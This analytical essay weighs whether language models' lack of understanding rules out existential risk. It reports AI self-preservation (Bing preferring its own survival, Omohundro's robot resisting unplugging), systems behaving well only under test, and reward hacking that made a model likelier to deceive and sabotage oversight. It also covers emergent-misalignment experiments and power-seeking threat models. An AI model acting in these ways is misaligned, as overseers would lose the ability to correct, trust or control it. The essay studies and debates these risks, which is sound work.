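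Suppose that John has no cats, one cat or two cats, that a third of speakers believe each, and that only three sentences are available: "he has none", "he has at least one" and "he has at least two". Leaving aside the end of the text, a speaker who believes he has two cats picks either of the last two sentences with probability ½ each time. Saying "at least two" and then "at least one" therefore has probability ⅓ × ½ × ½ = 1/12. Saying "at least two" twice has the same probability, so "at least two" entails "at least one". In the other direction, saying "at least one" and then "at least two" has probability 1/12, but saying "at least one" twice has probability 5/12, because speakers who believe he has one cat can say nothing else. The entailment therefore runs only one way, and we can detect it from the frequencies of the sentences alone.

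Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for speakers who balance being informative against being brief:

P(xy) / P(x$) = P(yy) / P(y$),

where $ marks the end of a text. The practical difficulty is the amount of data. They estimate that testing four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take 10 million times as much. A model would have to generalise from what it has read, and in 2022 they doubted that existing models could do so well enough.

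Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested whether the probabilities that real models assign to sentences reveal when one sentence entails another. They used standard collections of sentence pairs and models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The probabilities did reveal entailment, well above chance though far from perfectly, so earlier expectations for the models had been too pessimistic. On the broad collections, models that predicted text better also did better on the test. But the test mostly worked in reverse. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely, so its assumptions about speakers were wrong.

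This is probably because people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain or sum up. In the six kinds of text the researchers checked, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. They estimated that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. So the theory was wrong about how people speak, but the models had still learned something about which sentences follow from which. That is hard to reconcile with the third line if entailment counts as part of meaning. Bender and Koller could answer that it doesn't count, or not by itself, because it relates sentences to one another and not to the world.

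### A game board inside a language model

The 2021 paper went beyond the argument from form by denying that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". This claim seems testable by looking inside a model, and the best-known attempt uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small version of GPT trained only on transcripts of games, written as lists of moves such as A4, with no description of the rules or the board.

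*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later study of the same model, reports that it has 8 layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. The version most relevant here was trained on randomly generated legal games, so its task was to predict legal moves rather than good ones. It chose an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. There are far too many possible games for memorising to explain this accuracy.

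The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether each square is black, white or empty. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. They also changed the internal activity so that the probe would predict a different disc on one square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it.

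This last experiment is important because a probe might find information that the model never uses, whereas here changing the board inside the model changed its output. The 2023 study also found that a much simpler, linear probe could recover the board if it labeled pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This answered the worry that the earlier probe had worked out the board itself.

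*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, using one dataset of 132,588 championship games and another of 23,796,010 synthetic games. The paper defines a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves the world's structure. It reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found that different models had learned similar features. The 2022 result is therefore unlikely to have been an accident of one small network.

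Sceptics answer that Othello is a tiny world in which a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, while no collection of English sentences completely determines the state of the real world. Salvaggio is willing to say that a language model has a model of its own closed world, but he thinks that world consists of how people talk, including their biases and omissions, which isn't the same as the state of the real world.

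A more technical answer is that these internal models are patchy. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that language models can represent game positions and even the coordinates of real places. But it cites their failures to track changing situations, and 2024 work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on how easily they break down when conditions change. Vafa's team trained models on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave good directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist, and they performed worse when they had to take detours.

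*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) adds that a proper world model computes the next state from the current state and an action. Language models only continue a sequence, so the paper predicts that they will struggle with questions about what would happen if one thing were different. This seems right to me as a general worry about text, but it fits Othello badly because the tokens there are actions. The paper also acknowledges that a purpose-built world model can learn mere correlations too if it only watches without intervening.

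The word "any" is still too strong, because at least one system that learned only by predicting strings does base its output on a model of a world, though a very small one. How far this extends to large models and ordinary language is an open question, and the taxi study is a good reason not to assume that a model that performs well contains an accurate map.

In 2020, Bender and Koller granted that networks capture aspects of meaning such as similarity, but said that their internal representations lack an interpretation, a link to what they represent. The Othello model also lacks this link, because nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a wooden board from any other system with the same rules. If the missing link is the objection, finding a better map inside a model could never answer it.

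### A description or a forecast

Bender returned to the phrase in 2026, in a May post called "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" and in an IEEE Spectrum interview published on 30 June. She says that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She also grants that models that process images as well as text have an extremely thin kind of understanding.

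The concession follows from the 2020 definitions, since a captioned photograph pairs words with something outside language. But it oddly implies that a modest program that matches captions to photographs would understand a little, while a text-only program that could explain any theorem would understand nothing. The leading chatbots now process images, so step 1 as stated is slightly too strong for them, even by Bender's account.

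If "stochastic parrot" is only a description, no achievement by a machine can count against it. On this definitional reading of step 1, the denial of understanding follows from what "understanding" means, and step 1 may well be true of text-only models. Even Merrill and colleagues accept in their 2021 paper that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the real world, a system without access to that world cannot understand meaning.

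But the definitional reading places no limit on competence, meaning reliable success at a task, regardless of what happens inside the system. On this reading, an octopus whose advice saved A from the bear would still not understand that advice. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing computer systems by what people build them and use them to do. This is sensible, but such a description need not show how well a system works.

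Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They disagreed on this point with the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following rules, without understanding a word. On this predictive reading, denying that language models understand means predicting that they will fail at certain tasks.

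"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) reports that GPT-2 was asked to complete "Three plus five equals" five times and never gave the right answer. The paper says the problem is beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings. But in May 2020, weeks before the paper appeared at a conference, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-3, a pure language model in this sense, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-3's successors do far harder mathematics.

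Today's chatbots are not pure language models, because their makers also train them on images, people's ratings and tasks with checkable answers. A defender can therefore point out that their success does not refute the 2020 argument. But for the same reason, the argument does not apply to them. Bender and Koller say that their case does not cover systems with further training on tasks such as reading comprehension, and that a model could learn meaning to the extent that its extra data represent what people intend. A defender who relies on this reply therefore gives up the best argument for step 1 as a claim about current systems.

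It is easy to move from one reading to the other, as Bender and Koller do when they discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they suggest that it would instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Either response is reasonable, but only the first treats step 1 as a forecast, because the second would let step 1 stand however accurate the programs became.

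Bender said in a 2024 lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and again compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Her remark has the same ambiguity. She was wrong if she meant that correct answers are about as rare as they would be from the toy. She may have been right if she meant that the program does not aim at the truth, but that would still hold if its answers were correct 99 times in 100.

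Anyone who uses step 1 to argue against existential risk therefore faces a dilemma. The definitional reading may be true, but it doesn't limit what a model can do. The predictive reading would limit a great deal, but it is refuted when a model does a task it rules out, as happened with the sums.

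## Whether a machine must understand to cause a catastrophe

The claim that language models lack understanding, even if it puts no limit on their competence, could still count against existential risk if causing a catastrophe required understanding. Step 2 is the premise that it does. Bender and the other critics never stated this premise, so they never defended it. The fairest test is to check whether the arguments for existential risk require the machine to understand something at any point.

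Step 2 is about what a catastrophe requires, so it could be true whether or not today's models understand anything. But if they do, it is no reason for reassurance, because they already meet the requirement.

### A useful tool and a malicious person

In the misuse route, a person who wants to kill supplies the aim, the plan and any understanding the plan requires, so the machine only has to be useful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 2022, when Urbina and colleagues used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known chemical weapons. The system could do this without knowing what a war is, because the task only required it to be good at proposing molecules.

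Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, and it is hard to see how a chemical weapon could kill everyone. A pathogen is the greater worry because it spreads by itself. Swoboda and colleagues think that similar methods could make a pathogen deadlier and harder to treat, and that language models might guide people without expert training through the steps of making one. A sceptic about language models could reasonably object that instructions with one wrong step may be useless, but that objection is about accuracy rather than understanding. A printed manual does not understand biology, yet it would be dangerous in the wrong hands if its instructions were correct.

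Step 2 is backwards for accidents, because a machine's lack of understanding can make them more likely. If a government lets a program decide whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, the program's failure to understand the signal is part of the danger. The mistranslated greeting described in the 2021 paper was a small accident of this kind.

### What the arguments about misalignment require

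Arguments about misalignment are harder to judge because they often use words like "goal", "belief" and "awareness". Many of them go back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even AI systems with harmless goals will tend to behave harmfully unless their designers take care to prevent it. A later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

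Omohundro's chess robot multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total, or expected utility. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing people from unplugging it scores well. Getting money for chess books and tutors and breaking into other computers for more processing power also score well. The goal includes no penalty for theft or murder. Omohundro writes that the robot "believes" things and would behave like a "paranoid human sociopath", but the reasoning uses only a score and probabilities.

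In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, now known as instrumental convergence, that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. These aims include staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he allows that a highly intelligent system might contain nothing that works like human beliefs and desires. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

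Bostrom's paper also gives a reason to think that a lack of understanding could make things worse. Even if anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would refuse to wipe out humanity, he argues, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, emphasises the role of the people who set the goal. Swoboda and colleagues summarise his comparison with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. The danger requires people who specify something other than what they want, and a system that is good at delivering what they specified. Whatever granted Midas's wish did not need to understand what gold or food meant to him. A machine that did understand the purpose of a request might well be safer, if its makers had also built it to act on that purpose.

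Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set the argument out in six premises about what people will be able to build by 2070, why they would build it and how they could lose control of it. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. None of the premises mentions understanding. The systems he has in mind have these properties:

- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion;
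- agentic planning: they pursue objectives by planning ahead and acting on the plans, and they use models of the world to do it;
- strategic awareness: those models are accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Advanced capability is competence by definition. Carlsmith defines agentic planning and strategic awareness by what they allow an observer to predict, and places no constraint on the algorithms inside, although both terms sound more like descriptions of a mind. A system counts as a planner if it does something "close enough" to choosing actions by their modelled outcomes. By this standard AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a planner, although it models only the game. A thermostat is not, and neither is a program that writes a business plan on request. A strategically aware system could answer questions about as well as a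 person could, such as what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off, and would use the same models when planning.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a related requirement called situational awareness, which is that some systems will be "aware that they are AI systems" and aware of whether they are in training or in use. The argument only needs a system that can tell when it is being tested and behave well then but differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's engine software did with emissions tests. This is a narrower requirement than the self-consciousness that the wording suggests.

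Carlsmith's argument comes closest to the stochastic parrot description in the phrase "models of the world", since according to the 2021 paper a language model's text is not grounded in any such model. A system without a model of the world in any sense could not plan in the way Carlsmith describes, but his models only have to predict well enough for planning. For example, the Othello network's internal representation of the board would be good enough for planning moves, even though nothing connects it to a wooden board.

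### A planner that takes a detour

A small calculation shows how a system could seek power without grasping what anything means. Suppose a planning program can try for its goal at once, with a 60% chance of success, or first acquire extra resources and then try. It estimates a 90% chance of getting the resources and an 80% chance of reaching the goal once it has them. The longer plan succeeds with probability

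0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72,

so a program that compares the two numbers goes for the resources first. The goal might be winning at chess or counting the grains of sand on a beach, and the resources might be computing time or somebody else's money. The program multiplies and compares, and nothing in the calculation mentions meaning. With the other figures fixed, the detour is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting the resources is above 0.60 / 0.80, which is 75%.

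The example assumes that acquiring resources is among the options the program evaluates, that its goal gives no weight to the people who lose those resources, and, most importantly, that it can reliably estimate consequences. If it estimates a 90% chance of getting the resources when the true chance is 50%, its plan will succeed only 40% of the time, and it would have done better to act at once. A program that often makes this kind of mistake would cause problems for its owners but would be unlikely to take over the world.

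Bostrom and Carlsmith both attach conditions to the general thesis. Bostrom notes that acquiring resources may not benefit a system that lacks the technology to use them efficiently, or that competes with equally powerful rivals. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly supplies only one of two towns, but never considers plans that would give it more control. Training might produce systems like that, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice. He suspects this would be difficult, because the system would have to keep ignoring something useful that it could learn from its own models. These are reasons to doubt that misaligned systems will seek power, but they do not include a lack of understanding.

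Learning systems can find such detours even when nobody lists them as options. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders scored by staying out of sight and the seekers by spotting them, and neither team scored directly for touching an object. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp inside their room first. The programs learned to control resources without learning any language, although the trainers were not trying to discourage these strategies and a simulated room is much simpler than a stock exchange.

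### Playing a character with bad aims

Unlike these planners, a chatbot begins as a program that predicts text and may have no goal of its own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) take this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, and they are close to Bender on the question of minds. They write that there is "no-one at home" when a chatbot seems to fear for its survival. The model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely. It will therefore likely be helpful when the conversation reads like one with a helpful assistant, but it may produce a threat when the conversation has come to read like a film about a computer that turns on its makers.

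Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot keeps open a range of characters it might play and narrows that range as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who offers to think of an object will normally pick one and stick to it, but a chatbot need not have picked one at all. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then has the chatbot generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

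"Role play with large language models" argues that chatbots play characters rather than act on desires of their own, but it warns readers not to take much comfort from this. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. When a program can only display text, such a statement is just part of the role. Once the program can send email or use a bank account, a fraud it commits in that role takes real money, and it is little comfort to the victim that the program was only playing a part. Connecting chatbots to such tools was new when the paper was written and is now routine.

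Shanahan and colleagues worry that a language model could act out the familiar story of a machine that attacks people to save itself, because such stories are in its training data. This complicates the suggestion, which critics make by joking about Skynet and the *Terminator* films, that people's fear of AI comes from fiction. Projection may explain why a user sees a frightened mind behind the model's words, but the program could still do harm with the user's password.

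Shanahan and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that such an agent could do at least as much harm as a human under severe threat. The harm would depend on how competent the agent is and how long it stays in character. An agent that drifted between roles would be bad at conspiring, although they note that a program playing twenty questions can commit itself to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Their account covers only models without further training on people's ratings, and they admit that it may fit models with such training less well. One study they cite found that some training of this kind makes chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

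### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A model can also take on a bad character without a user coaxing it into one. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, and a team at OpenAI reproduced and extended their experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). According to that paper, Betley's team trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result Betley's team called emergent misalignment.

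Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether training on bad material other than code would also make a model broadly misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. They then tested the copies on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

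To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a tool that breaks its internal activity down into about 2.1 million patterns, and looked for those that had grown stronger. Ten of these controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies' activity suppressed such answers. Training on just 200 harmless examples fully removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

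These results fit the role-play account well, and later work has strengthened the connection. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four other models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as high as 62% by strengthening single patterns. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to those patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the assistant that users talk to.

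Other researchers doubt that a villainous character is the right explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining the effect by anthropomorphising the model, and looks instead at how training data generalise. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the bad training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The right explanation matters for preventing the effect, but none of these explanations requires the model to understand what it writes.

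A more serious doubt is whether the effect is robust. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced misalignment. Just 40 examples of safe advice removed most of it, and the last round failed to bring it back, so the safe advice seemed to have made the model resistant to further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. A change that depends on the length of the answers looks more like pattern-matching than a deliberate turn to malice. That may support step 1, but it doesn't support step 2, because the answers were still malicious.

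The experiments do not show that a model could cause a catastrophe. Most of them measured answers to questions, and recommending a bank robbery is not the same as planning one. The researchers also deliberately chose bad training data. Wang and colleagues came closer to the conditions that worry Carlsmith when they trained a model on reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores its work) in real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but the model did become more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

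### Persuasion by volume

Understanding seems like it should matter for persuasion, which Carlsmith lists among the tasks that bring power. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that people converse by keeping track of what the other person has in mind, and that a language model's text is not grounded in anything of the kind. If a system that doesn't understand other minds were bound to persuade badly, that would give step 2 some support.

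*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this ability, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

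| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching made little difference. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, and they still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

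The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The restriction cut the checkable factual claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for less, 75%, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

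Bender could find much here that fits her description. The AI seems to have won by producing many plausible statements very quickly, and it gained little from their being true. But it still won, which is what matters for step 2. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

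These effects are modest by the standard of existential risk, and most of them faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. Participants had volunteered for a study, and the AI argued for whatever the researchers told it to. The results are therefore better evidence of what a person could do with a persuasive machine than of what a machine would do by itself.

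### Long plans in a changing world

The best defence of step 2 begins with how the planner gets its percentages. In chess or a short sales conversation, a system can learn what works from a vast number of earlier cases. It would have no successful examples of taking control from humanity to learn from, and a failed rehearsal would put people on their guard. The plan would also run for months or years while governments, markets and rival systems reacted to it. A system that had learned only which moves usually follow which would have nothing to rely on once events stopped resembling its training data. It would need to understand how the world works well enough to predict the results of actions nobody had tried.

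Carlsmith provides some support for this. He thinks planning is most useful in complex, unfamiliar settings with few chances for trial and error, and he links strategic awareness to a basic capacity to "understand what is going on". The octopus's failure with the bear and the taxi models' trouble with detours fit the same pattern.

Long plans also magnify small weaknesses. If a plan has 100 steps that all have to succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds with probability

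0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 0.90. A system can do better by noticing and repairing its mistakes, but in an unfamiliar situation that requires some grasp of what has gone wrong.

It is plausible that a misaligned system would need understanding to seize power. The claim doesn't apply to misuse, where a person can do the long-range planning and use the machine for the parts it does well. Even in a misaligned system, each part may not need to understand. Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's planning with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The combined system is a strategic planner even though no single program is.

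Carlsmith also warns against inferring too quickly that a machine will need some capacity for a task because humans use it, and he considers the record of such arguments "quite poor". Self-driving cars, for example, manage with very little of the broad picture of what is going on that one might have expected driving to require. Takeover may be different because, unlike driving, it has no fixed rules. But that is another prediction about what machines will need, and earlier predictions of this type give little reason for confidence.

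The defence also changes step 2 by using "understanding" to mean the ability to predict consequences and carry out long plans in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can test for this form of competence by giving a system long, unfamiliar tasks. To reach step 3, a critic must then read step 1 as a claim that language models lack this ability. The definitional reading of step 1 leaves open whether they have it.

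## Whether the models' achievements are only apparent

Tests can show whether a language model carries out long, unfamiliar tasks, but a critic can still dispute whether its successes reflect competence. According to step 3, today's models are neither an existential danger nor a stage toward one, and signs to the contrary are projection. If projection explained all their apparent achievements, the models would have little competence to worry about.

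### Why readers imagine a mind

Bender and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that the coherence of a machine's text is "in the eye of the beholder". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces this to readers' habit of picturing an author to make sense of a text, which the 2021 paper also describes. She contrasts this habit with the common belief that an author packs meaning into words and a reader unpacks it. The habit works well on anything a person wrote, even if the reader has the wrong idea of that person, and readers apply it just as automatically to a program's output.

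Bender's main historical example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. If someone typed "You hate me", the program swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to ask what made the person think so. If the word "everybody" appeared, it could ask "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw these rules to realise that the program understood nothing. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and when psychologists proposed using it to make therapy more widely available.

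The same pattern recurred in 2022 with LaMDA, a much better program. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, declared the chatbot sentient, largely on the basis of conversations in which it wrote about its feelings. But a program trained on what people write about their feelings will produce such sentences whether or not it has feelings. Lemoine worked with such systems for a living, so technical knowledge evidently gives little protection against being misled by them.

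Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It explains a belief by a cause that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. One can state it with probabilities. Let M be the claim that a chatbot has a mind and I a reader's impression that it has one. Then

odds of M given I = prior odds of M × P(I | M) / P(I | not M).

If a reader would get the impression just as easily from a mindless program, the fraction is 1 and the odds neither rise nor fall. Someone who thought the odds were 1 to 99 before talking to LaMDA should still think so afterwards. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck at "full" gives the driver no reason to believe that the tank is full or that it is empty.

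People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that a program that produces fluent language is intelligent. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Margaret Mitchell (2026), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, calls this "an error in logic". She is right, but the fact that people make this error does not settle whether the program is intelligent.

### Results that do not depend on an impression

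The debunking argument applies when the evidence is that a text seemed intelligent to someone. Examples include a chatbot's statement that it fears being switched off, an essay that merely sounds wise, and much mathematics written in ordinary prose. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité who uses language models heavily, warns about the mathematical case in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). A model can surround one false step with pages of sensible mathematics, and a polished style makes the error harder to notice.

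Whether a formal proof is correct does not depend on its author's understanding or on a reader's impression of it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". Nesterov admits that mathematicians never wrote their papers this way in practice. But they can now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step in the same way whoever wrote the proof.

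For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to code that passes hidden tests. An engineer writes tests that the model never sees, and a computer checks whether the model's program passes them. The argument doesn't apply to the persuasion experiments either, because they measured changes in people's opinions and donations. Those changes would be real even if people were mistaken about the persuader's mind.

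Bender tries to extend the objection from impressions to test scores. In the encyclopedia article she argues that claims about a model's "capabilities" extrapolate from a finite set of test questions and are unsupported without a theory of how the system beats random guessing. She also suggests that testers see "reasoning" where the program is only outputting likely words. This is a fair warning about the word "reasoning" and about tests whose questions may have appeared in the model's training data. But testers can establish that a system is competent without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and repeated trials on new patients were enough to show that it did.

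Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem people care about. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. A statement is usually short, though, and reading it requires much less trust than reading the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in that article's title is 17.4 million lines long and passed six checkers. No human has read it, so no human's impression of it can explain why it passed.

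### "Just by chance"

Bender remarked in November 2024 that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". If this were true as a claim about how often models are correct, it would explain away such results. Long proofs are a good test of the claim because a single wrong step ruins the whole proof. Suppose that a proof has 200 steps and that a system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole proof is then right with probability p²⁰⁰.

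| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 200 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 6 in 10⁶¹ |
| 90% | about 7 in 10 billion |
| 95% | about 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | about 13% |

A system that chose each step by tossing a coin would almost never write a long correct proof, and one that got each step right nine times in ten would rarely succeed either. A system that regularly writes such proofs must either be very reliable at each step or have some way of removing its mistakes.

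A proof checker provides such a way. If one complete attempt succeeds with probability q, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

and the checker picks out the successful one. At 95% per step, 100,000 attempts give about a 97% chance of a correct proof. At 90% per step, the same number of attempts gives a chance of about 0.007%, so repetition makes up for a modest error rate and is almost useless against a larger one.

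Checking each step as it is written helps far more. A system that is right 90% of the time then needs about 200 / 0.9 ≈ 222 tries in total, and even the coin-tosser needs only about 400. The coin-tosser's figure is too low, though, because the checker only establishes that a step is valid. "Seven equals seven" is valid but doesn't help prove a theorem. The system still has to choose useful steps from an endless supply of valid ones.

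The assumption of independence is also generous. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find faults in a promising argument, but he doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it ran models repeatedly on the same software tasks. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

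METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64, and failed all six times on another one in 64. Its actual record is what we would expect from a system that can do some tasks and not others. It might never succeed at the tasks it always fails, even with a thousand more attempts.

As a claim about frequency, then, the remark is false. The slides of the lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender 2024), support a more charitable reading. The phrase appears there in a list of reasons why chatbots are a poor replacement for search engines. The next slide adds that even a chatbot that was 100% correct would be a bad way to get information, because people who simply receive "the answer" stop refining their questions and comparing sources. Bender's objection therefore seems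 to be that the system does not aim at the truth, since a complaint about the number of errors would not apply to a chatbot that made none.

A mercury thermometer does not aim at the truth either, but people rely on its readings because of how its makers built it. Something similar now applies to language models in mathematics and programming, where developers train them by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. After such training, a correct answer is no coincidence, even if nothing in the system cares about being correct. In the slides, Bender also writes that a search chatbot that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time. The reason is presumably that people stop checking the more accurate one. This is hard to reconcile with step 3, because it implies that a system can become more dangerous as it becomes more reliable, with no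 change in what it understands.

### Two theorems and a week of programming

Physical Superintelligence, a startup, announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on 6 November 2026. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it in 2009. It concerns polynomials in a string of bits, with values that always stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and then averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

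f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v measures how much the polynomial varies and d is its degree.

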